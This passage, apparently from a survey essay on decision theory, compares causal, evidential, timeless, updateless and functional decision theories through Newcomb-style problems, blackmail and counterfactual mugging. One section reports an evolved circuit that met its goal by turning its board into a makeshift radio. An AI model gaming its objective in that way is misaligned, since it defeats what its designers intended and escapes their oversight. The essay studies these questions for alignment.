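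The rule breaks with orthodox CDT, which scores both acts using one set of probabilities, the ones you have while you are choosing. In the envelope game, orthodox CDT recommends X until you are seven-eighths sure that you will take it, and Y after that. Chloe's rule requires X however sure you are. It judges each envelope by what you would believe if you took it, as EDT does, but then compares that envelope with what the other would have paid in the same circumstances. (With three or more options, Gallow himself accepts a slightly different rule.)

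In the envelope case, Chloe recommends the envelope that leaves her with $10 on average over the one that leaves Erica with a certain $20. She can defend this as she does in Newcomb's problem, by pointing out that Erica typically has $100 in X and doesn't take it. Her position is consistent, but she set out to explain which riches are a sign of rationality, and by her measure someone can be more rational than her friend and still foreseeably poorer on average.

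### What counts as an opportunity

Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, also questions whether two-boxers lack an opportunity at all, borrowing a device from the debate about free will. Harry Frankfurt imagined a schemer, Black, who will step in if Jones is about to do something Black doesn't want. Jones happens to do what Black wants, so Black never acts, but many philosophers think Jones had no opportunity to do otherwise.

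In Ahmed's version of Frankfurt's case, Black has put a chip in Jones's brain to detect a signal that is always present when Jones is about to press a button marked M. Another button, O, pays $1,000. If the chip detects the signal, Black rigs the machine so that both buttons pay an extra $1,000,000. Jones presses O, the signal never occurs, and he gets $1,000. This is a Newcomb problem in which pressing M corresponds to one-boxing. Jones was free to press M, since Black never interferes with his choice. Black had also ensured that Jones couldn't press M without getting the million, just as Frankfurt's Black ensures that Jones can't do otherwise. So Jones had an opportunity to get the million.

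A two-boxer can reject the argument by denying that Black takes away anyone's opportunities in the original story. Ahmed claims only that she must choose between this denial and accepting the argument. She can also point out that his machine never fails a person who presses M. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, some people take one box and find it empty, so taking one box doesn't guarantee the money.

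In *Richness and rationality*, Adam Bales tries to state a condition for fair comparison that doesn't favor either side. Suppose people with black hair get $1,000,000 for pressing a button marked "black", people with blonde hair get $100 for pressing one marked "blonde", and everyone gets nothing for pressing the wrong button. If the groups are the same size and 99% of each press their own button, people who press "black" average $990,000 and people who press "blonde" average $99. The blondes who pressed "blonde" still chose correctly. Bales concludes that earnings reflect rationality only if the people we compare are alike in everything except their decisions and whatever their decisions *make a difference to*. Hair color is neither a decision nor something the decisions make a difference to, so we can't judge the two groups' rationality by comparing their earnings.

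Everyone can accept this, but whether the comparison in Newcomb's problem is fair then depends on what "making a difference" means. If it means causing something, a fair comparison requires the contents of the opaque box to be the same for both players, so comparing the average one-boxer with the average two-boxer is unfair. If it means providing evidence of something, the contents may differ, and the comparison is fair. So the argument from riches works only for people who have already rejected the causal reading, and with it CDT.

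Lewis reached a standoff by asking whether one-boxers must accept the two-boxers' explanation of who gets rich. Bales places the disagreement one step earlier, in the test that any comparison has to pass, and the deadlock he describes also covers cases that Lewis's proof doesn't address. Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden proposed one such case in 2016. A perfect predictor, Houdini, fills three crates according to which one he expects you to take. People who take crate A get $1,000,000, and people who take crate C find all three crates empty. Yet B pays more than A if Houdini foresaw A, and the same otherwise, so a causal theorist won't take A. Once she is sure she won't take A, C pays more than B if he foresaw B, and the same if he foresaw C, so she takes C. Hare and Hedden thought this broke the stalemate, because she did no better than someone who took A from the same empty crates. Bales replies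 that she also did no worse, so calling C a mistake still requires the evidential reading. He is right about the logic, though her defense is weaker here than in Newcomb's problem, where she at least has an extra $1,000.

Wells's game is harder to fit into this deadlock. On either reading, Eva's decision about the fee makes no difference to what is in the box, and the coin puts the same contents in the box for both players. Eva and Casey dispute whether Eva's knowledge of what she will do later is part of her circumstances or part of her way of deciding.

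### A game that changes its winner

Weatherson's own example suggests that earnings would be a poor way to judge between the two theories even if everyone agreed about what opportunities the agents had. Chooser sees how a fair coin lands and announces "Up" or "Down". Demon doesn't see the coin, but it has already predicted, almost infallibly, what Chooser plans to say for each result. After the announcement, Demon guesses how the coin landed, wanting only to be correct. The table shows Chooser's payoffs.

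| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "Down" | 0 | 44 |

If the coin lands heads, everyone says "Up". If it lands tails, an evidential theorist expects to get 44 by saying "Down", because Demon will have foreseen it and will conclude that the coin landed tails. Saying "Up" is worth only 34 to her, because Demon will have foreseen that she says "Up" whatever happens, will learn nothing, and will guess at random. So she says "Down". But this plan also reveals to Demon when the coin lands heads, and she then gets only 40, so she averages 42.

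Someone who follows Gallow's rule says "Up" on tails as well, because "Up" pays 12 more than "Down" when Demon expects "Up", while "Down" pays only 4 more than "Up" when Demon expects "Down". Demon never learns anything from this player, who averages 220 on heads, 34 on tails and 127 overall. Weatherson says Ahmed's objection to Wells doesn't apply, because after tails both players believe the same things about what they would have done on heads.

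If the 400 were below 60, the evidential theorist would be the richer of the two, although neither player's reasoning would change. That payoff can occur only when the coin lands heads, and on heads they both say "Up". So which player earns more depends on a payoff that neither considers in the one choice they disagree about.

Weatherson doesn't offer this as a reason to reject EDT, and he points out that followers of Gallow's rule still earn less than followers of EDT in Newcomb's problem. He objects to the argument itself, which favors the theory you would have been best off adopting at the start. EDT and Gallow's rule both evaluate options only by what can still happen from the moment of choice, and he thinks no one can coherently defend such a theory by citing its followers' earnings. He leaves open whether the argument works for theories that aren't limited in this way, such as the one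 Levinstein and Soares defend.

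## The decision theories written to satisfy the criterion

Weatherson's objection applies to theories that evaluate your options only by what can still happen once you are choosing. Yudkowsky had wanted a theory without that limit since 2008. By 2017 he and others had written three such theories, called timeless, updateless and functional decision theory. At every stage they decided which ideas to keep by how much agents who followed them would earn.

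### From a slogan to a method

In January 2008, Yudkowsky announced that he had a decision theory but didn't publish it. On 13 August 2009, Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, wrote in *Towards a New Decision Theory* that there seemed to be "little hope" of seeing Yudkowsky's theory soon, so he had assembled his own, partly from ideas discussed on the site. It came to be called updateless decision theory (UDT). Six days after Dai's post, Yudkowsky summarized his own theory in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. His long paper on timeless decision theory (TDT) followed in 2010. The institute that published it, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also published the 2014 report by Soares and Fallenstein. Yudkowsky and Soares published *Functional Decision Theory* in 2017.

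The method comes from the 2008 essay, in which Yudkowsky proposed starting with the agents who end up rich. He and his colleagues collected problems on which CDT and EDT disagree or both do badly. They worked out what a follower of each theory would earn, and counted it against a theory if a rival earned more on a problem they considered fair.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin *Functional Decision Theory* by comparing what CDT and EDT earn. Each earns more than the other on some problems, so a person could beat both by following CDT on some days and EDT on others. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a reason to doubt both theories. They list other advantages of their own theory, such as that its followers never need to bind themselves in advance or pay to avoid information. But they add that "utility has primacy", so they would probably endorse binding yourself or staying ignorant if it earned more.

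Under this method, an absurd-looking act counts little against the theory that recommends it. The theory tells you, for example, to refuse a blackmailer even when refusing is about to leave you far worse off than paying would. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that "these are odd conclusions", and consider the worry that a theory this odd might earn less than its rivals on some fair problem nobody has thought of yet. Parfit would have counted the absurd act itself as evidence against the theory.

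### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky builds TDT on causal graphs, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for working out what an intervention would do. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. To imagine acting differently, you set the node for your act to a new value, cut the arrows leading into it, and recompute everything downstream. This is one way to compute U. In Newcomb's problem, this procedure has you take both boxes, because the prediction isn't downstream of your act and so changing the act doesn't change the probability of the million.

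Yudkowsky thinks such a graph leaves something out even when nobody has a choice to make. Suppose two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected both machines completely, and you know that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, but not which. You might pay $1 for a bet that wins $10 if the Mongolian screen shows 669,186, and the same for a bet that the screen on Neptune shows 669,168. But you wouldn't pay ten cents for a bet that wins $100 if *both* happen, because the two screens will show the same number.

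An ordinary causal graph wrongly gives the last bet a one-in-four chance of winning, because once you know the full physical state of each machine, it treats your remaining uncertainty about one screen as independent of the other. Yudkowsky adds a node for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each screen. The node represents your uncertainty about a result that is already fixed, not a physical cause.

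A decision can also be the result of a computation. Yudkowsky imagines Andy, whose mind runs on a computer. Experimenters copy Andy and put the copy through Newcomb's problem. They then fill the opaque box for the original Andy only if the copy took just the opaque box. Andy chooses later, so he can't affect what the copy did. But he and the copy run the same computation, so the causal graph needs a node for that computation's output, with arrows to both choices.

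TDT tells Andy to choose as if he were setting that node.

- Output "one box": the copy takes one box, the experimenters fill the opaque box, and Andy gets $1,000,000.
- Output "both boxes": the copy takes both, the opaque box stays empty, and Andy gets $1,000.

Andy takes one box. A causal theorist would set only the node for Andy's own act, which leaves the copy's choice where it was. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, the rule is to choose "as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". The formula has the same shape as the others:

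Value of A = the sum, over all outcomes O, of P(if this computation yields A, then O) × the utility of O

The gum case has the opposite result. The gene doesn't depend on what your reasoning concludes, so setting the node to "chew" leaves your chance of carrying the gene unchanged and lowers your chance of an abscess. Gloria, the ideal agent who always makes the type of decision with the best outcome, needed to know what each type leads to, and the new node is meant to provide that information.

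Yudkowsky also argues that causal theorists model their own choices differently from other people's. Bob, a causal theorist, has watched a thousand games and can easily predict what is in the opaque box from what a player does. When his own turn comes, he switches to a graph in which his choice is unrelated to the contents. Yudkowsky asks why Bob thinks he is a special case. Suppose the predictor has filled the box in 63 of the past 100 games, and Bob sees a third button that takes both boxes and also bets $100, at 5-for-1, that the opaque box is full. Bob's graph gives the bet a 63% chance of winning, for an expected payout of $315. He presses the button and loses his $100, because the predictor foresaw that he would take both boxes and left the opaque box empty.

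This argument only works against a careless causal theorist. Yudkowsky grants that Bob can avoid the bet if he foresees his own choice and expects an empty box. Bob can then say that he uses the same beliefs for everyone but asks a different question when he decides. Lewis said the same about the two kinds of conditional.

Yudkowsky claimed in 2009 that TDT would solve 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature, but he was less confident about the details. If the predictor doesn't run an exact copy of Andy, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's computation to the prediction and attaches a chance of error, a step he calls "somewhat ad-hoc". He also put off stating the full algorithm because he wanted to add further steps, so the 2010 paper explains how to draw the diagram and the core of the procedure but doesn't contain a finished theory.

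### Updateless decision theory

Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* starts with an AI that has to choose the output of its own program, S. S receives a string of data containing all the AI's memories and observations. The AI has a list of programs that might describe the universe, and preferences about how they run. For each output S could give, the AI works out how those programs would run, then chooses the output with the highest expected utility.

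Newcomb's problem is easy to write as a program of this kind. The program runs S on the description of the two boxes and puts in the million if S answers "one box". It then runs S again on the same description to determine the payout. The payout is $1,000,000 if S answers "one box" and $1,000 if S answers "both", so S answers "one box". Dai's version doesn't need a special node for the decision, because S appears twice in the program. If the predictor reasons about S without running it, the AI has to judge how likely the predictor's conclusion is to match its own. Dai leaves this to a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which he doesn't claim to know how to build.

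The theory is called updateless because the AI never narrows down its list of possible universes when it learns something. It keeps its original probabilities and considers what would happen across all the universes if it responded to the observation in one way or another. Usually this leads to the same choice as updating. Dai's example is an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the AI states the probability that the ball will be red, and its score is higher the more probability it gave to the color drawn. Suppose the first ball is red. An ordinary reasoner updates and says 4/9. The AI instead considers every order in which the balls might come out, and works out which answer, given after seeing one red ball, would earn the highest average score. That answer is also 4/9.

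The two ways of reasoning recommend different actions when someone else responds to what you would do after an observation other than the one you made. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, for example, a predictor rewards you if you would have made a payment had a coin landed the other way.

Dai's first version chooses the best output for the observation S has received, which isn't enough when copies have to coordinate. Suppose two copies of the AI are in separate rooms. One sees the number 1 and the other sees 2, and they win only if one answers "A" and the other "B". The best answer to "1" depends on the answer to "2", so the copies may not settle on different answers if each considers only its own number. The plan "say A if you see 1 and B if you see 2" always wins. "Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)", posted in February 2010, proposed a repair, and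 later versions choose a complete policy.

Soares and Fallenstein separate UDT into two ideas: choosing policies, and choosing the output of your algorithm wherever it matters. A causal agent who chose among policies would refuse to pay the researcher in their blackmail story, as long as the researcher's prediction still depended on the policy. But it would still pay in Retro Blackmail, because it would treat the researcher's conclusions about its original code as fixed. To refuse there, it also needs the second idea, which Soares and Fallenstein credit to Yudkowsky and, independently, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn.

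Proponents of choosing policies argue that an agent who does so never has to earn less than an agent who updates, on average over everything that might have happened. The agent who chooses policies can always do what the updater would do, by picking the policy of responding to each observation as the updater would. The updater can't always do what the agent who chooses policies would do. But someone who has already observed what did happen may not care about that average.

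### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) generalizes the idea behind TDT. According to *Functional Decision Theory*, you should treat your decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. Anything that computes the same function, or models it accurately, gives a matching output. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence, and they say that it holds between your decision and Newcomb's predictor but not between your decision and a disease.

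They present the three theories as one formula with three ways of reading the word "if":

Value of A = the sum, over all outcomes O, of P(if I do A, then O) × the utility of O

The table applies it to Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. As before, p is the probability that the opaque box is full.

| Theory | How to imagine doing A | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
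| EDT | Suppose you learned that you had done A | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| CDT | Set your act to A and change only what the act causes | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| FDT | Set the output of your decision function to A and change whatever depends on it | $990,000 | $11,000 |

EDT and FDT give the same figures here for different reasons. The evidential theorist considers what she can infer about the box from her choice, while Fiona, who follows FDT, considers what the predictor would have concluded if her decision function had a different output.

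Fiona knows she follows FDT and that FDT takes one box, so she is 99% sure that the million is in front of her. An obvious objection is that she should then take the extra $1,000 too. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that for her to take both boxes, her function would have to output "both boxes", and a predictor who understands the function would have foreseen that. So when she imagines taking both, she imagines a box that is probably empty.

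Proponents of functional decision theory think that when a causal theorist imagines choosing differently while the prediction stays the same, she is like someone imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. She can reply that people aren't calculators, or that a hand can slip. But these replies are weaker if she also says that the predictor is nearly perfect because he understands how she reasons.

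Yudkowsky and Soares also use the calculator to answer the dominance argument. Two-boxing dominates if you hold the prediction fixed while changing the act, but one-boxing does better if you hold fixed the *link* between the prediction and the act. They argue that each theory of "if" has its own version of dominance, so dominance can't decide between the theories. They would rather compare how much utility agents get by following each theory. That comparison isn't neutral either, because Bales's test for whether it is fair depends on the same disagreement over "if".

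FDT also avoids updating, by a slightly different method. The node that Fiona sets represents her function's output for a particular observation. If she had seen something else, she would set a different node instead of revising her probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses whole policies, as later versions of UDT do, but leave it out of the paper because they think it matters only in some problems with several agents.

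### Keeping score

The table gives the results of the method as average earnings. Newcomb's problem uses the 99% predictor, and I explain the other problems below.

| Problem | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $990,000 | $11,000 | $990,000 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Smoking lesion | $500,000 | $501,000 | $501,000 |
| Evidential Blackmail | −$100.2 million | −$0.6 million | −$0.6 million |
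| Death in Damascus, with a coin for sale | $500,499 | about $500 | $500,499 |

FDT comes first or ties for first in every row. The second row is Lewis's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, played against someone who reasons exactly as you do.

The smoking lesion problem has the same structure as the gum case, with a lesion in place of the gene. People with the lesion have a 99% chance of fatal cancer, and people without it have a 1% chance. Smoking does no harm and is worth $1,000 to a person, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. People who smoke can therefore expect $1,000 more than they would get by refraining.

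*Functional Decision Theory* concedes that if everyone around the evidential theorist also followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking would no longer be correlated with the lesion. The problem therefore works only if her statistics come from people who decide differently from her and she doesn't know this. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the probabilities they gave her are false. But they consider a problem fair only if the agent's beliefs are accurate, so by their own standard they shouldn't count this row against EDT.

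Soares and Fallenstein gave an example without this flaw. In Evidential Blackmail, a rich AI thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts perfectly how the AI would respond to a letter asking for $100 million. He sends the letter only if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and the AI will refuse. The letter explains all this.

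Paying can't prevent a scandal, but when an evidential AI gets the letter, paying is evidence that there is no scandal. The AI pays because it expects to lose $100 million by paying and $150 million by refusing. The researcher foresees this and sends the letter whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time. The AI loses $100 million in those cases and $150 million in the others. An AI that refuses gets the letter only when there is a scandal, so it loses $150 million in 0.4% of cases and nothing in the rest.

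The evidential theorist can still defend herself as Ahmed and Price defended Mary, who bet on the Red Sox. The table counts every AI, including those that never received the letter, but among the AIs that did receive it, those that pay lose $50 million less than those that refuse. Causal theorists won't accept this defense, because they would refuse to pay in any case.

The last row is a harder case for causal theorists. Death tells you in Damascus that he is coming for you tomorrow, and he has already written down the city where he predicts you will be. You can stay, or spend $1,000 to flee to Aleppo. You value surviving at $1,000,000. Death predicts you perfectly unless you choose by tossing a truly random coin. The coin costs $1 and gives you a 50% chance of escaping.

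Under FDT, you should buy the coin, because without it Death will be wherever you go. Carl, who follows CDT, imagines changing cities while Death stays put. Whichever city he expects to choose, Damascus or Aleppo, the other looks safer. If he stops when he is evenly torn, each city seems to give him about a 50% chance of surviving, so the coin adds nothing and he declines to pay $1 for it. Yet he would still say that he is certain to die without it. This counts against CDT more than Newcomb's problem does, because Carl turns down something he believes would help him.

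### Problems the new theories lose

The method can also count against the theories it produced. A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* devised a game that TDT loses. Omega has built AIs that follow TDT and invites you to submit your own. The AIs then play a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players cooperate, they get 5 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. Omega's AIs know what you submitted, but not which opponent they are facing.

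Suppose you submit an AI that follows CDT. Each of Omega's AIs considers it equally likely that its opponent is another TDT player, which will make the same choice it does, or your AI, which will defect. Cooperating is then worth 2.5 and defecting is worth 1, so Omega's AIs cooperate and you get 6. If you submit a TDT player, everyone cooperates and you get 5. Under TDT, you should therefore submit a program that doesn't follow TDT.

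Yudkowsky replied that, if he wanted to defend his claim, he would call this outside the class of problems TDT was meant for. Omega's AIs respond to how your decision depends on theirs, rather than directly to your decision. He also suggested that TDT players might defect against anyone who submitted a CDT player, to remove the incentive to submit one. That raises the question of who gets to commit first, which he listed as unsolved.

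In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a game that punishes anyone who acts as a copy of Fiona, who follows functional decision theory (FDT), would. Fiona always loses, while people who follow other theories may win. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be fairer to compare her score with that of Carl, who follows causal decision theory, in a version that uses a copy of *Carl*, but they don't know how to make such conversions in general. They also say they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair problem on which FDT loses.

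This claim is less impressive than it sounds, because the people who looked for such a problem also decided which losses were fair. The two games above show how hard it is to judge fairness strictly. A theory's defender can always ask whether a loss reveals a defect in the theory or in the problem.

### Imagining that a fixed computation gave another answer

All three theories depend on logical counterfactuals, which are suppositions that something logically impossible is true, and nobody has worked out how to evaluate them. A deterministic program has only one possible output for a given input. To choose, it has to consider what would happen if it gave some other output, which is like asking what would follow if 678 times 987 were 669,168 instead of 669,186.

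Yudkowsky points out that any deterministic agent who compares several choices faces the same difficulty, because all but one of the worlds she imagines are impossible. He claims only that a TDT agent doesn't yet know which ones are impossible, whereas a causal agent imagines worlds that she can already see are impossible, such as one where Andy and his exact copy choose differently. He also admits that because we observe only the results of the choice we make, theories about the other choices, including his own, are "eternally unfalsifiable".

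Yudkowsky's last argument for imagining the alternatives as TDT does is that you will then win on Newcomb-like problems. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he says that we can construe counterfactuals "in whatever way generates a winning decision theory". He therefore uses the criterion both to rank finished theories and to decide how to construe counterfactuals, which evidence can't settle. This risks circularity, because the gum case showed that we need some view about what depends on a choice before we know whose success to copy.

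Soares and Fallenstein examine two ways to make the idea precise, and both fail. The first is to draw a graph that contains algorithms as well as physical causes. An agent would need some way to recognize its own algorithm in the world, even when it is disguised or in another programming language. It would also have to handle partial resemblance, such as an opponent in a Prisoner's Dilemma who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The right graph for this case is clear, but nobody knows how to generate it from a description of the world.

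The second way is to search for proofs. The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. Starting with the best, it looks for a proof that a policy would lead to that outcome, and it adopts the first policy for which it finds one. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect simulator, the best outcome is $1,001,000, and there is no proof that either policy leads to it. The next best is $1,000,000, and there is a proof that taking one box leads to it, because the simulation runs the same algorithm as the agent. So the agent takes one box, and the procedure doesn't require a graph.

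This method is precise, but no real computer could carry it out, since it must know whether a proof exists at all. It also fails in simple cases, such as a program that always outputs "Low" in a game where High is worth 3, Med is worth 2 and Low is worth 1. We can prove that the program doesn't output Med. Because a false statement implies everything, we can also prove that if the program outputs Med, it gets 3. If the method checks Med before High, it will conclude that Med is the program's best policy.

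The procedure doesn't make this mistake about itself. If it found a proof that it won't choose a policy, it would rate that policy as leading to the best outcome and choose it, which would make the proof wrong. So if the axioms of arithmetic are consistent, it never finds such a proof. But a general theory of good decisions should work for other programs too. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it counts as an agent, and they aren't sure it makes sense to ask what the rock "could" have chosen.

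Soares and Fallenstein also describe a game in which the method loses to a weaker player. A human and an agent using proofs each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each is paid the number they wrote, and otherwise neither gets anything. The human has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor, so she writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, which is the best reply. It earns less because it can predict her. This result is embarrassing by the standard that people had used against CDT, and Soares and Fallenstein call it uncomfortable.

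Three years later, *Functional Decision Theory* did not solve this problem. Yudkowsky and Soares first write the theory with an operation that makes a logical statement true and updates everything else accordingly. They then say it isn't clear how to define the operation, and ask for a graph as an input instead, arguing that CDT needs one too. They call working out the right graph from observation "perhaps the largest open problem" for their theory. Pearl has explained how to discover causes by experiment, but nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence.

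How the graphs are drawn affects how much the table of earnings can prove. Fiona takes one box and smokes because her graphs connect her decision to the prediction but not to the lesion, and both graphs were drawn by hand. Most people who accept the idea behind them would draw these two the same way. It is less clear how to draw the graph for a predictor who relies on nationality or on a brain scan.

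### Why they thought AI needed this

Soares and Fallenstein argue in their report that we need decision theory to align AI systems smarter than humans with human interests. Only some of their reasons depend on the winning criterion.

Their first reason is that testing isn't enough. They cite an experiment in which a program meant to evolve an oscillator circuit instead turned the tracks on its own circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A very capable AI will also meet situations its programmers didn't imagine, so they want a theoretical reason to expect that it will decide well. Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem can agree with all of this.

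They also argue that people who can't define the best decision in theory are "probably not ready to construct heuristics" for finding it in practice. This argument requires some standard for the best decision, but that standard need not be how much an agent earns. Causal theorists would also have a problem to solve, since no one has explained exactly how to represent a real machine's action as a single node in a causal graph. The action is the joint result of a great many transistors, some of which may overheat if the machine thinks too hard.

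They rely on the criterion when they argue that CDT isn't good enough. They object that CDT recommends "low-scoring actions" on problems where high scores are possible, and that blackmailers could exploit programs that follow it. A causal theorist can agree that these actions score low and still deny that they are wrong.

The same is true of their claim that an AI following CDT wouldn't fully repair itself. They define an agent's optimization target as what it wants together with how it imagines the alternatives, and object that an AI rewriting itself would keep the target it has at that moment. Someone who thinks CDT is right wouldn't consider that a flaw.

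Another reason, from *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, is that an AI able to edit itself ought to be reflectively consistent. This reason doesn't refer to earnings, and programmers could want reflective consistency just because an agent that plans to replace its own decision rule is hard to predict. But alphabetical decision theory is stable too, so they would need some further standard.

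Soares and Fallenstein also considered what to do if nobody solves the problem in time. We might build an AI to work out which decision theory humans would have wanted after thinking about it for longer. We would not need a complete theory first, but the AI would have to choose one before it knew which was right, and we would have to trust whatever method it used.

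## Cases where the winning policy requires a losing act

Functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) rank an agent's possible policies by their average payoff, including in situations she can already see she isn't in. Sometimes the policy with the best average guarantees her a loss in the situation she is in. "Rational agents should win" then supports opposite advice, depending on when winning is judged. She should stick to the policy and take the loss if it is judged before she learns her situation, over all the situations she might meet, but drop the policy if it is judged from within her situation.

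These two readings are easy to confuse in Newcomb's problem because you can't see what is in the opaque box. Gibbard and Harper considered a version in which you can see inside it.

### A million dollars in plain sight

In their variant, the subject looks inside the opaque box before deciding whether to take the visible $1,000 as well. They imagine a million subjects, of whom 1% find $1 million in the box, and 1% of those also take the $1,000. Most of the other subjects find the box empty and take the $1,000.

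| | Found $1,000,000 (10,000 people) | Found nothing (990,000 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Left the $1,000 | 9,900 people with $1,000,000 each | Few or none |
| Took the $1,000 | 100 people with $1,001,000 each | Nearly all, with $1,000 each |

If everyone who found nothing took the thousand, the takers average about $1,101 and the leavers average $1,000,000. The argument from riches therefore seems to imply that you should leave the thousand, even when you already have the million. Maximizing either U or V means taking it, since $1,001,000 for certain is better than $1,000,000 for certain. Gibbard and Harper thought it plainly irrational to leave the thousand and concluded that the argument from riches must be faulty.

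This is awkward for evidential theorists, who use the taunt against two-boxers but face it themselves once the box is open. Greene makes the general point that in a world with transparent boxes, causal and evidential theorists both tend to end up poor, and followers of some third theory could ask both why they aren't rich. He also mentions a principle from Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve that if you know you would think one option best whatever you learned, you should choose it now. Someone who would take both boxes on seeing the million, and also on seeing nothing, should by this principle take both with the lid on. An evidential theorist has to reject the principle. But it only requires the same answer in both versions of the problem, so a person who leaves the thousand in both can accept it.

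*Functional Decision Theory* (FDT), by Yudkowsky and Soares, uses Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and she puts in the million only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. Fiona, who follows FDT, sees both boxes full and compares leaving the $1,000 with taking it.

- Leave the thousand: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
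- Take it: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The $1,000 at the end of each line is what Fiona gets if the second box is empty, since she then loses nothing by taking the thousand. Most people would drop those terms because they can see that the box is full. Fiona keeps them because she is choosing how her decision procedure responds to a full box, and the predictor predicted that response before deciding what to show her.

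Yudkowsky and Soares answer in effect that critics who call leaving the thousand absurd are assuming the rule under dispute. The choice looks absurd only if you compare acts while holding the contents of the box fixed, and they reject that comparison here as they did in answering the dominance argument. Their answer is sound, but any theory could be defended against a charge of absurdity in the same way, so defenders of leaving the thousand also need a positive reason for it.

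Yudkowsky and Soares say Parfit's hitchhiker is the same problem. A driver will rescue you from the desert, which is worth $1 million to you, only if he expects you to pay him $1,000 afterward, when paying can no longer help you. Yet many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this is because the money on the table is vivid in one story and death in the desert is vivid in the other, or because refusing to pay feels like betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that intuitions that depend so much on how the story is told deserve little trust. However, this also weakens the intuition that you should pay the driver, which they want to keep.

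A commenter on Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* tried to remove the temptation of the million dollars with a story about a dog walker, which Schwarz then tidied up. On Monday, Alice gives Fred $20. On Friday, she asks for $9 back, though she can't make him pay. She convinces him that before paying him she had read about FDT, worked out that it would require him to return the $9, and been so amused that she gave him $20 instead of $10. If Fred's theory has him return the money, he ends up with $11, and if it has him keep the money, he probably received only $10. So under FDT he should return the $9. The structure is the same as with the transparent boxes, but few people will feel that Fred has won.

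According to Greene, Arntzenius calls people who would leave the thousand dollars "insane". Greene attributes this reaction to the disagreement over whether to test acts or ways of deciding.

### Paying for a coin that landed the wrong way

Someone who takes only the full box in Newcomb's problem gives up $1,000 but still gets the million. In 2009 Vladimir Nesov described a problem, counterfactual mugging, in which the person who gives up money gets nothing back. Omega, an honest and nearly perfect predictor, tells you that it tossed a fair coin and got tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. You hadn't heard of the game before, and you will never play it again.

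Before the toss, the two policies compare as follows.

- Pay if asked: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950
- Refuse if asked: $0

After the toss, paying costs you $100 and refusing costs nothing. Before the toss, a policy of paying has the higher expected value, even if Omega's predictions are far from perfect. If Omega predicts payers and refusers equally well, any accuracy above 50.5% is enough.

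The problem separates theories that update on what the agent has seen from theories that don't. An agent who updates learns that the coin landed tails and assigns heads a probability of zero, so she gives the $10,000 no weight. This is true under both EDT and CDT. In Newcomb's original problem, an evidential theorist can treat her choice as evidence about a box she hasn't opened, but here she already knows how the coin landed, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it. A UDT agent keeps the probability of each result at one half and pays, because paying is part of the better policy. Fiona also pays, because she sets her procedure's output for the case in which Omega asks her for money, and what Omega would have done after heads depends on that output.

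Suppose 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers play, and Omega predicts them all correctly. Half of the payers receive $10,000 and the other half lose $100, so together they make $4,950,000, while the refusers make nothing. But among the people Omega asks for money, every refuser is $100 better off than every payer. Which group can use the taunt therefore depends on whether we count everyone or only the people Omega asks for money.

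The best argument for paying starts from a contract. Everyone, including causal theorists, accepts that if Omega had offered you a contract to pay, before the toss, you should have signed it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as if you had. Otherwise your success depends on hearing about each problem in time and having a way to bind yourself, which can take a lot of resources.

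A critic will reply that you never agreed to pay. Someone whose house didn't burn down last year doesn't owe an insurer the premium just because buying a policy in January would have been wise. But an insurer pays nothing to people without a policy, whereas Omega would have paid you without any agreement. The question is whether money you would have received if the coin had landed differently is a reason to give up money now. Someone who wants the most she can get given everything she knows will say no, while someone who wants to act on the plan she would have chosen beforehand will say yes, even if they agree on the facts.

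### Refusing to pay a blackmailer one dollar

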